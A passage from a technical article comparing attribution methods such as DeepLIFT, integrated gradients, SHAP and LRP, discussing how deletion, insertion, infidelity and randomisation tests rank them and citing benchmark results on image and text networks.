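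On the hidden-layer probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more than they did with the interventions. The similarity between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on many networks is therefore not evidence that either method predicts the effect of changing a feature.

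## What do the tests of attribution methods measure?

Xie and Al-Moubayed judged attributions by changing features and measuring how the output changed. Most tests of attribution methods work this way, but they differ in which features they change, what they replace them with and what counts as a good result. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight such tests in one notation and shows that some of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

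### Removing features

The deletion test replaces features one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each step. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k replacements, the result is the average output:

DEL = (1/n) · Σₖ F(x⁽ᵏ⁾), for k = 1, …, n

The deletion test removes the top features first, and a lower score is better because the output should fall early if those features matter. The insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the top features first, so a higher score is better. With text, researchers often remove a chosen set of words all at once. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when those words are removed, which should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain, which should be small.

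All of these tests check whether scores predict how the output changes, but they use only the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the test results, so satisfying completeness does not in itself improve a method's result.

The tests can also conflict. Take

F = x₁ − 2·ReLU(x₃ − x₂)

at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1, and let removal mean setting a feature to 0. In this network, x₃ lowers the output by 2 unless x₂ cancels it. Suppose that one explanation names x₁ as the most important feature and another names x₂.

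| Feature named | Drop when it is removed | Drop when only it remains |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 |

Comprehensiveness ranks x₂ higher, while sufficiency ranks x₁ higher. Both rankings are valid, since the output depends most on x₂ but x₁ can produce it alone. The Shapley value doesn't determine which feature matters more, because it gives both a score of 1.

### What replaces a removed feature

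In a linear model, replacing a feature's value xᵢ with bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give the feature this same score when they use the baseline b. A method whose baseline matches the test's replacement value therefore gets the best possible deletion score.

If a test replaces pixels with a value other than the method's baseline, the order of the scores can reverse. Suppose the output is x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ is a bright pixel (0.9) and x₂ a black one (0). Their scores are 0.9 and 0 relative to black, but 0.4 and 1 relative to mid-grey (0.5). A test that paints pixels grey would penalize a method with a black baseline, although each ranking is correct for its own baseline.

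Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show in *Back to the Baseline* that the choice of replacement can change which kind of method scores best. On linear models, replacing features with zero favours gradient times input and integrated gradients. If the test adds random noise instead, the output changes by the weight times the noise, whatever the feature's value, and they find that plain gradients score best. In the two-investment example, replacing with zero tests for the $105,000 that x₁ contributed, while adding noise tests for where the next dollar should go.

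They also ran the deletion test on ResNet50, an image classifier, with over 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods changed depending on what replaced the deleted parts of the image. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80 percent of its score came from images very unlike the training data, so the steadiness is not reassuring. None of the existing replacements they tried removed the information while keeping the images reasonably natural.

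Retraining deals with the problem of unnatural inputs because the new model is trained on masked data. In a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), researchers mask the top-scoring features throughout the training data, train a new model, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random masking. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests, though each measurement requires a full training run.

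But because ROAR retrains the model, it measures the information about the labels that only the top features provide, not which features the original model used. Suppose two features always have the same value and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the first all the credit. After that feature is removed, the retrained model can use the second, so accuracy doesn't fall and the attribution looks worthless.

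### Testing the size of the scores

Infidelity does depend on the size of the scores. The researcher subtracts a random change I from the input and compares the actual difference in output with the one that the scores predict:

INFD = E[(Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²]

Here E is the average over the random changes and φᵢ is the score of feature i per unit of change. If a method reports total contributions, they must first be converted to scores per unit of change. Otherwise the score of 105,000 for the first investment would predict that investing one dollar less lowers the final capital by $105,000.

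The result depends heavily on the size of the random changes. The function p from the previous section rises from 0 to 1.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. At that point, every complete method gives x a score of +1, while the gradient is −1.

| Amount subtracted from x | Actual difference in output | Predicted by the complete score | Predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
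| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Testing with small changes to the input favours the gradient, while resetting the input to the baseline favours the complete score. If that reset is the only change tested, every complete method has an infidelity of zero, however it divides the credit among the features.

### Random weights and human boxes

Adebayo and colleagues' weight randomisation test is much easier to pass. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checks whether the heatmap changes. In a companion test, the researcher trains the model on shuffled labels instead. If the heatmap stays the same in either test, it can't explain what the model learned. Passing proves little, though, because a program that turned the weights into arbitrary scores would also pass.

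Localisation tests compare a heatmap with markings made by people. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that someone drew around the object. Intersection over union divides the number of pixels shared by the marked region and the heatmap's top-scoring region by the number that lie in either. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 60, the result is 60/140, or 0.43.

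Tests that score a heatmap by how well it covers the object in a picture measure plausibility, which is how closely the heatmap matches what a person would expect. If a network recognises a butterfly by the leaf it sits on, a faithful heatmap will highlight the leaf and score badly. A heatmap that highlights the middle of every picture would score well on many photographs, because people tend to centre their subject.

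### Networks with a known answer

*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of unit tests for attribution methods, notes that without known correct scores, most metrics show only how methods compare with one another. One way to get a known answer is to train a network on artificial data in which only certain features determine the label, but the network may not use all of those features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to 100 percent accuracy on such data and found that it used the objects at the edge of the picture and ignored the relevant ones in the centre.

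They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of several colours and outputs the most common of these colours. Each pixel of a counted colour adds the same amount to its colour's total, so a correct attribution should treat these pixels equally.

Even this answer depends on assumptions. Zhang and colleagues point out that it agrees with the sensitivity and symmetry axioms, so it isn't independent evidence for them. It also depends on using the right baseline. Integrated gradients passed their test when the baseline was the true background colour but failed when it was black, although the two colours differ by only 20 brightness levels out of 255.

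The known answer can also be used to check other tests. Zhang and colleagues built one version of the network that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that responds to them unpredictably, as trained networks often do. They ranked attribution methods by the known answer and by three common tests. One of these, Sensitivity-N, compares the total score of random sets of features with the drop in output when those features are removed. The table gives the rank correlation between each test and the known answer.

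| Test | Unfamiliar colours ignored | Unpredictable response |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On the more realistic version, insertion was almost useless as a guide to which methods were right.

### Scoring an axiom

Some benchmarks use the axioms as metrics. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on models that process documents. One of its 17 metrics was the completeness error, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output. Measuring this gap can expose faulty software, but as Sarpong and Commey note, a method that has completeness as an axiom passes trivially. A low error then confirms that the method works as designed, without being separate evidence that the individual scores are correct.

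An error of zero is also easy to fake. Suppose the output rose by 1 and a random number generator produced scores of 5 and −3. They add up to 2, so subtracting 0.5 from each gives 4.5 and −3.5, which add up to 1.

Deletion tests can be circular in a similar way. Saifullah and colleagues used the same replacement values in the tests as in the attribution methods, and occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall. Occlusion replaces parts of the input and records the drop in output, which is nearly what the deletion test does.

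### A different set of axioms

In February 2026, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise*, proposed four axioms about stability:

- A little noise in the input should change the scores only a little.
- If two features carry the same information, the scores should agree with those obtained after merging the two.
- A small update to the model should change the scores only a little.
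- A small shift in the data should change the average scores only a little.

They measure each with an index, 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the scores before and after the change. All four concern whether irrelevant facts affect the scores, but they cover many more such facts than implementation invariance does.

DeepLIFT fails the second axiom. Sengupta and colleagues show this with a linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose two features are always equal but have different weights. If the weights are 3 and 1 and both features are 1, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives the features scores of 3 and 1, although they carry the same information. Sengupta and colleagues also prove that DeepLIFT satisfies the other three axioms as long as no unit is exactly at the threshold between on and off.

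This is a weak argument against DeepLIFT in particular. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value also give 3 and 1, as they do for any plain weighted sum with these weights. In Sengupta and colleagues' table, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have the same marks on all four axioms. The scores also describe the model correctly, since it responds three times as strongly to the first feature.

The formal version of the axiom is stricter still. It drops the duplicate feature's score and requires the remaining scores to match the explanation of the merged input. If merging leaves the outputs unchanged, completeness requires the full list and the merged list to have the same total, so the remaining scores can match only if the duplicate scored zero. Even an equal split between the two features would violate the axiom. Someone who accepts it has to give up completeness in such cases.

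The index has the same weakness as the completeness error. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a method returning the same scores every time gets a perfect 1, and so does their own method, MCIR, by construction. They therefore treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient. The index can also depend on units. If scores in dollars move by an average distance of 1, the index is 0.5, but if the same model reports thousands of dollars, the index is 0.999.

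### How far do the metrics agree?

Saifullah and colleagues found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness metrics, including sufficiency and two based on deletion curves. These metrics used the same replacement values and grouping of features, so they would share any errors those caused, which makes their agreement less impressive. Two other metrics were not useful. Infidelity gave nearly identical results for almost every method. Monotonicity, which requires the output to move steadily in one direction as features change in order of importance, was usually zero because a little noise can break the pattern.

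Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier study in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly with each other, and the method that came first on one metric often came last on another.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) prove in *DeepFaith* that one explanation can be the best on ten metrics at once. Their proof assumes that there are non-negative scores whose sums track the effect of removing any set of features, but such scores don't always exist. In the network x₁ − 2·ReLU(x₃ − x₂), removing x₂ changes the output more than removing x₁, so x₂ needs a higher score than x₁. Removing x₂ and x₃ together changes nothing, so their combined score has to be lower than that of x₁, which is impossible unless x₃ has a negative score.

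Shanklin and colleagues seem right to argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement because a list of scores doesn't come with a definite claim about the model. One reader may take a high score to mean that the output depends on a feature, and another that the feature is enough to produce the output. The metrics test different claims, so the choice between them depends on how people will use the explanation.

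### Can a test overrule an axiom?

The standard tests are poorly suited to detecting the fault that Sundararajan and colleagues found in DeepLIFT. For the equivalent networks f and g, Rescale gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1). Both sets of scores rank x₁ first, and the two networks have the same outputs, so the deletion test gives them the same result. The results would differ only if the difference in implementation changed the order of the features.

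Infidelity can detect this, but which scores do better depends on which inputs the test sets to zero. If it sets x₁ or x₂ to zero with equal probability, the infidelity is 0.25 for the scores from f, which integrated gradients also gives, and 0.5 for those from g. If it sets only x₂ to zero, only the scores from g are exactly right.

An axiom is a requirement rather than a prediction, so no test can refute it directly. A test can refute a claim about what the axiom achieves, such as the claim that complete scores predict the effect of a small change. It can also show how much violating the axiom matters on trained networks, which a counterexample can't do.

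Whether that should decide the choice of method depends on what the attributions are for. US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes of this rule: discouraging discrimination and helping applicants improve. Changing the stated factors and rerunning the model directly tests whether the reasons help applicants improve, so for that purpose there is more reason to choose a method that does well on this test than one that merely satisfies another axiom. When the purpose is to discourage discrimination, good test results cannot replace implementation invariance, because the lender may have a reason to hide something. The same applies to any outside audit.

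## How does DeepLIFT score against methods that satisfy the axioms?

Breaking the axioms has not made DeepLIFT consistently worse in tests. It beat integrated gradients in its developers' 2017 experiments. In two large recent comparisons, it scored higher in one and lower in the other. Both comparisons used the Rescale rule, so recent evidence about RevealCancel is much scarcer.

### The 2017 experiments

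Shrikumar and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits with 99.2 percent accuracy, then tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they took each pixel's score for "8" and subtracted its score for "3". They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or 20 percent of the image. A good attribution should pick out the strokes that an 8 has and a 3 lacks. They measured success by the change in log-odds, which is how far the network's preference shifts from the old digit to the new one.

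RevealCancel did better than the other backpropagation-based methods. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and using ten integration steps instead of five made little difference. Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation, which integrated gradients corrects, is uncommon in networks trained on these digits. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made DeepLIFT's results worse.

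Their other experiment used simulated DNA. They generated sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of short patterns, called motifs, to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's, and a quarter neither. They trained one network on three tasks: detecting GATA1's motif, TAL1's motif, and the presence of both.

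On the third task, a clear TAL1 motif in a sequence with both motifs should get a positive score. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave it a total score of zero or less. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel never did. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, also avoided this error, but it gave TAL1 positive scores on the GATA1 task, where TAL1 is irrelevant. Using Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only on the last layer gave the cleanest scores.

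Detecting two motifs together is much like computing min(x₁, x₂). Integrated gradients and Rescale give all the credit for a minimum to the feature that limits it, while RevealCancel splits the credit. The experiment therefore favours the behaviour that Shrikumar and colleagues designed RevealCancel to have. But the Shapley value also splits the credit for a minimum, and it satisfies the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. The DNA result is a reason to prefer splitting the credit, but a biologist who wants to do so could get a similar answer from sampled Shapley values without breaking those axioms, using far more computation.

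### DeepLIFT ahead on photographs

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward pass as a two-player game and derives new attribution methods from it. It compares them with existing methods, including DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, on 565 photographs with pixel-level outlines of the object. Papers that promote a new method may not show older ones at their best, but there is no obvious reason for this one to favour DeepLIFT over integrated gradients or vice versa.

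Two of the tests measure localisation. One records the share of the attribution that falls inside the outline, and the other records how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside it. Two more tests remove parts of the picture and record the output. Pixel flipping covers the first 20 percent of the pixels, and selectivity removes square patches until nothing is left. Lower scores are better on both. LRP-ε is a common rule for layer-wise relevance propagation, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the picture.

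| Network | Method | Share inside outline | Top pixel inside | Pixel flipping | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.542 | 0.701 | 9.32 | 6.05 |
| VGG-16 | Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 0.770 | 11.89 | 6.44 |
| VGG-16 | SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 0.782 | 9.24 | 5.77 |
| VGG-16 | LRP-ε | 0.613 | 0.832 | 8.61 | 5.69 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.543 | 0.727 | 5.29 | 4.52 |
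| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.510 | 0.635 | 5.83 | 4.95 |
| ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | 0.549 | 0.789 | 5.17 | 4.43 |
| ResNet-50 | LRP-ε | 0.603 | 0.775 | 5.14 | 4.32 |

On ResNet-50, DeepLIFT scores better than integrated gradients on all four measures, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap only for the share inside the outline. On VGG-16, DeepLIFT scores better on the two removal tests but worse on localisation. Integrated gradients is slightly more stable on both networks when noise is added to the image.

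SmoothGrad's results make it doubtful that DeepLIFT gains anything by depending on how a network is implemented. SmoothGrad satisfies implementation invariance, and it does better than DeepLIFT on seven of the eight comparisons in the table. DeepLIFT does better only when just the first 5 percent of the pixels are removed. But SmoothGrad doesn't satisfy completeness, so these results don't favour the whole set of axioms either.

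The removal tests also rank pixels by the size of their scores and ignore the sign, which affects every method that gives negative scores. For example, the function x₁ − 2x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero has correct scores of 1 and −2. The test removes x₂ first, which raises the output from −1 to 1, so a method loses points for correctly identifying x₂ as the stronger influence.

The choice of baseline may also explain some of DeepLIFT's lead on the removal tests. *Playing the Network Backward* specifies a black image for integrated gradients but describes DeepLIFT's baseline only as a reference input. The tests fill removed pixels with the picture's average colour, so DeepLIFT would have had an advantage if its reference was closer to that average than black is. Sarpong and Commey list sensitivity to the baseline as a failure of both methods, so a fair comparison has to give both the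 same baseline.

### Integrated gradients ahead on most tasks

Guo and colleagues compared their method, DeepFaith, with up to 14 others on 12 tasks. They ranked the methods on each of ten metrics and averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both used a baseline of zero.

| Data | Network | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | DeiT | 7.8 | 5.8 | 12.0 |
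| Retina scans | EfficientNet | 7.6 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Retina scans | ResNet-50 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Photographs | DeiT | 6.4 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| Photographs | EfficientNet | 7.0 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Photographs | ResNet-50 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 3.3 | 6.1 | – |
| Film reviews | Transformer | 5.6 | 6.4 | – |
| News | LSTM | 4.9 | 7.9 | – |
| News | Transformer | 5.9 | 5.9 | – |
| Health survey | Small network | 2.8 | 4.4 | – |
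| Wholesale customers | Small network | 5.2 | 2.3 | – |

Integrated gradients is ahead on eight tasks, DeepLIFT on three, and they tie on one. Some of these results are unreliable. The detailed table for photographs with DeiT repeats the one for retina scans with EfficientNet line for line, so readers can't check the ranks of 6.4 and 7.0. On the news data, integrated gradients and plain gradients have identical scores to three decimal places on eight of the ten metrics with the LSTM and on nine with the transformer. Two methods that differ so much should not agree that closely, and it looks as if the same attributions were used for both. Without these three tasks, integrated gradients leads six to three.

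The size of the lead depends on the choice of metrics, because several of the ten measure nearly the same thing. For example, region perturbation is the average drop in output during a deletion test, so it and the deletion score must add up to roughly the original output. For photographs with ResNet-50, they add up to 0.744 for integrated gradients and 0.742 for DeepLIFT. Two more metrics remove the highest-scoring features first, so a method that does well on deletion tends to rank well on all four.

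That happens to favour integrated gradients. On all four tasks with convolutional networks, it beats DeepLIFT on these four metrics, while DeepLIFT beats it on insertion and on a similar test that removes the lowest-scoring features first:

| Data and network | Deletion, integrated gradients | Deletion, DeepLIFT | Insertion, integrated gradients | Insertion, DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scans, EfficientNet | 0.259 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.847 |
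| Retina scans, ResNet-50 | 0.250 | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.932 |
| Photographs, EfficientNet | 0.103 | 0.243 | 0.397 | 0.575 |
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 0.078 | 0.232 | 0.368 | 0.526 |

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Some of these gaps are very large, and they favor different methods. Integrated gradients is the better choice here for finding the features whose removal hurts the prediction most (deletion), while DeepLIFT is better for finding a set of features that is enough to produce the prediction (insertion). The average rank doesn't show this difference, and a different mix of metrics could have reversed the ranking.

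The two benchmarks also rank DeepLIFT and integrated gradients in opposite orders, even though both explain a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and remove the highest-scoring parts first. *Playing the Network Backward* works with pixels, ignores signs and records the network's raw output, while Guo and colleagues work with 196 patches and record a score between 0 and 1. The benchmarks may also fill in removed regions differently, which Picard and colleagues found is enough to change the ranking of methods. It is hard to say which difference matters most.

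The film review results are easier to explain. DeepLIFT ranks 2.8 places below integrated gradients on the LSTM but only 0.8 places below it on the transformer. Ancona and colleagues had already found that the two methods diverge on an LSTM, where DeepLIFT can lose completeness. DeepLIFT's clearest loss on text is therefore in a case where it may violate the one major axiom it normally satisfies.

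These rankings are very weak evidence about the Shapley value. Guo and colleagues estimated it with Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted regression to the model's outputs on random sets of features. They used only ten samples per explanation, too few to determine the shares of 196 patches. On the health survey, which has eight features, 2⁸ = 256 runs would have given the exact values. A method that satisfies every axiom in theory can still score poorly when it is estimated from so few samples.

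Averaging over baselines did not help DeepLIFT much either. The averaged version, Deep SHAP, ranked better than plain DeepLIFT on only two of the six image tasks.

DeepLIFT's speed advantage is much clearer. For photographs with DeiT, it took 15 milliseconds per explanation, while integrated gradients with 30 steps took 95. On the small health survey network, the times were 0.27 and 2.8 milliseconds. Hoarau and colleagues also present DeepLIFT as the method that needs less computation to show which pixels activate a network's internal units. Their guarantee that the selected units are sufficient for the prediction holds with either method, because it concerns the units, not the heatmap.

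### A network with a known answer

Zhang and colleagues set the weights of their colour-counting networks by hand, so they know which pixels matter and in which direction. They tested Deep SHAP, not plain DeepLIFT. Their F₁ score combines the share of attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the attribution covers. A method passes if its score is at least 0.5.

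Deep SHAP passed when the signs of the scores were ignored. It failed when positive and negative scores were checked separately, because it often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The same pattern appeared with a VGG-16 network trained on photographs. A user could therefore trust the heatmap to find the relevant object but not to show whether a given pixel raised or lowered the output.

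The wrong signs more likely come from the choice of baselines or the final softmax than from Rescale's dependence on the network's wiring. In the uniform-weight version of the network, each colour detector looks at a single pixel, and the later layers add up the detectors' outputs. Rescale is complete, so it gives each pixel exactly the change in its own detectors' outputs, however those detectors work inside. With the true background colour as the baseline, every counted pixel gets the correct score for its colour's total.

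This network processes each pixel separately and combines them only in the final addition, so it is also a poor test of implementation invariance. Integrated gradients, which satisfies the axioms, failed on this network when its baseline was slightly too dark. On this evidence, choosing the right baseline matters more than choosing between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

### Randomised weights

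DeepLIFT was the only one of eight methods to pass the sanity checks in *When Explanations Lie*, which randomised the weights of three image classifiers, starting with the layer nearest the output. The heatmaps of the other seven hardly depended on the later layers. Those layers distinguish between classes, so one version of LRP produced almost the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph.

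This happens because several of these methods pass back only positive contributions. Suppose that every layer has two units, and that each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the shares are (0.667, 0.333) after one layer, (0.556, 0.444) after two, and (0.50001, 0.49999) after ten. If it all starts at the second unit, the shares after ten layers are practically the same. The starting point represents the class being explained, so an explanation for "cat" comes out almost identical to one for "spaniel".

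*When Explanations Lie* proves this in general. Under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every vector in the same direction. DeepLIFT avoids this because negative weights turn positive contributions negative and negative ones positive, so the two kinds keep mixing. In the experiment, removing this mixing made DeepLIFT's heatmaps lose the information from later layers too, as the theory predicts.

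DeepLIFT does as well as integrated gradients on this test, but no better, because gradients also have signs and avoid the problem. DeepLIFT passes even though its attributions depend on how the network is implemented, so this dependence isn't enough to make a method fail. The other methods must fail for a more specific reason, which for most of them is how they treat negative contributions.

*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the test. The table gives its rank correlations between the sizes of the heatmap scores before and after randomising every convolutional and linear layer. A correlation of zero means that no resemblance is left.

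| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.216 | 0.224 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.250 |

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients again give similar results. Both multiply by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the heatmap partly reflects the image whatever the weights are. That would explain why they retain more than the plain gradient does.

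*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) is more favourable to methods that fail randomisation tests. It interprets their heatmaps as showing the input information that the network uses, rather than as scores for the inputs. It also notes that such methods have helped people detect spurious correlations. If this interpretation is right, a heatmap can fail a randomisation test and still be useful, but its numbers shouldn't be read as shares of the output.

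### Relevance propagation and transformers

LRP also depends on how the network is built, yet it often does better than both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on convolutional networks. LRP-ε beats both on every measure in the first table of this section, and LRP ranks above both on three of the four convolutional tasks in Guo and colleagues' ranking. Tuning may account for part of LRP's advantage. *Playing the Network Backward* tried seven settings of LRP-ε on separate images and kept the best, while DeepLIFT had only one setting and integrated gradients varied only in the number of steps.

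In Guo and colleagues' comparison, LRP fell to ranks of 12.0 and 10.2 on DeiT, a transformer that classifies images. Two operations in transformers disrupt LRP. One is layer normalisation, which divides a token's features by a measure of their own spread, and the other is the multiplication in attention layers. With these operations, LRP's ordinary rules produce scores that no longer add up to the output.

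One remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation as constants and pass relevance back only through the signals they multiply. This restores the total but gives inputs no credit for their effect on those constants. For example, if x₁ sets an attention weight and x₂ is the signal, the output is x₁·x₂. At (1, 1), freezing the weight gives x₂ all the credit and x₁ none, although the output depends on both equally. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each one half. AttnLRP, a set of rules from 2024, also propagates relevance through the softmax and the multiplication.

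These adapted rules did well on ViT-B/16, another image transformer, but *Playing the Network Backward* did not run DeepLIFT on that model. LRP-γ is the variant of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions.

| Method on ViT-B/16 | Share inside outline | Top pixel inside | Pixel flipping | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.458 | 0.513 | 7.93 | 5.71 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 | 7.02 | 5.03 |
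| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 | 4.45 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 | 4.58 |

SmoothGrad falls behind here, unlike on the convolutional networks. The two LRP methods beat it on all four measures and took about 0.1 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for SmoothGrad. Their heatmaps also changed more than those of integrated gradients when the experiment randomised the weights, with rank correlations of 0.03 for LRP-γ and 0.12 for AttnLRP, compared with 0.27 for integrated gradients. Of all these results, this is the best evidence that a method can gain by using the network's structure.

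Language models use the same kind of attention, but the ranking might differ on text, which has no outlined objects and no obvious equivalent of an average colour. People also use attributions differently with language models. *Playing the Network Backward* cites work that uses attributions to identify the attention heads involved in retrieval and to steer a model's output. For someone looking for particular heads, dependence on the network's internal structure is hardly a fault, since the heads are part of that structure and an equivalent network might not have them. But errors matter more in these uses, because a wrong score can lead to a wrong change in the model, not just a misleading picture.

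### Isolating the effect of the axioms

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of satisfying the axioms. RevealCancel did best in 2017 on tasks that reward splitting credit between features that matter only in combination. Whether Rescale did better or worse on photographs depended on the metric, and perhaps on the baseline. It did clearly worst on text in an LSTM, where the gates can make it violate completeness as well as implementation invariance. The LRP methods that did so well on ViT-B/16 differ from integrated gradients in smoothing, tuning and baseline as well as in their use of the network's internal structure.

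A cleaner experiment would keep the function and the attribution method the same and change only how the network implements the function. Pahde and colleagues did this for LRP and Excitation Backprop by folding normalisation layers into neighbouring layers. The benchmark results changed substantially, rising on one network and falling on another.

Rescale isn't affected by that particular rewrite, but attaching enough copies of the idle network f − g to a ResNet-50 would make its DeepLIFT heatmaps useless. The results in the tables therefore apply only to DeepLIFT on these architectures as people normally build them.
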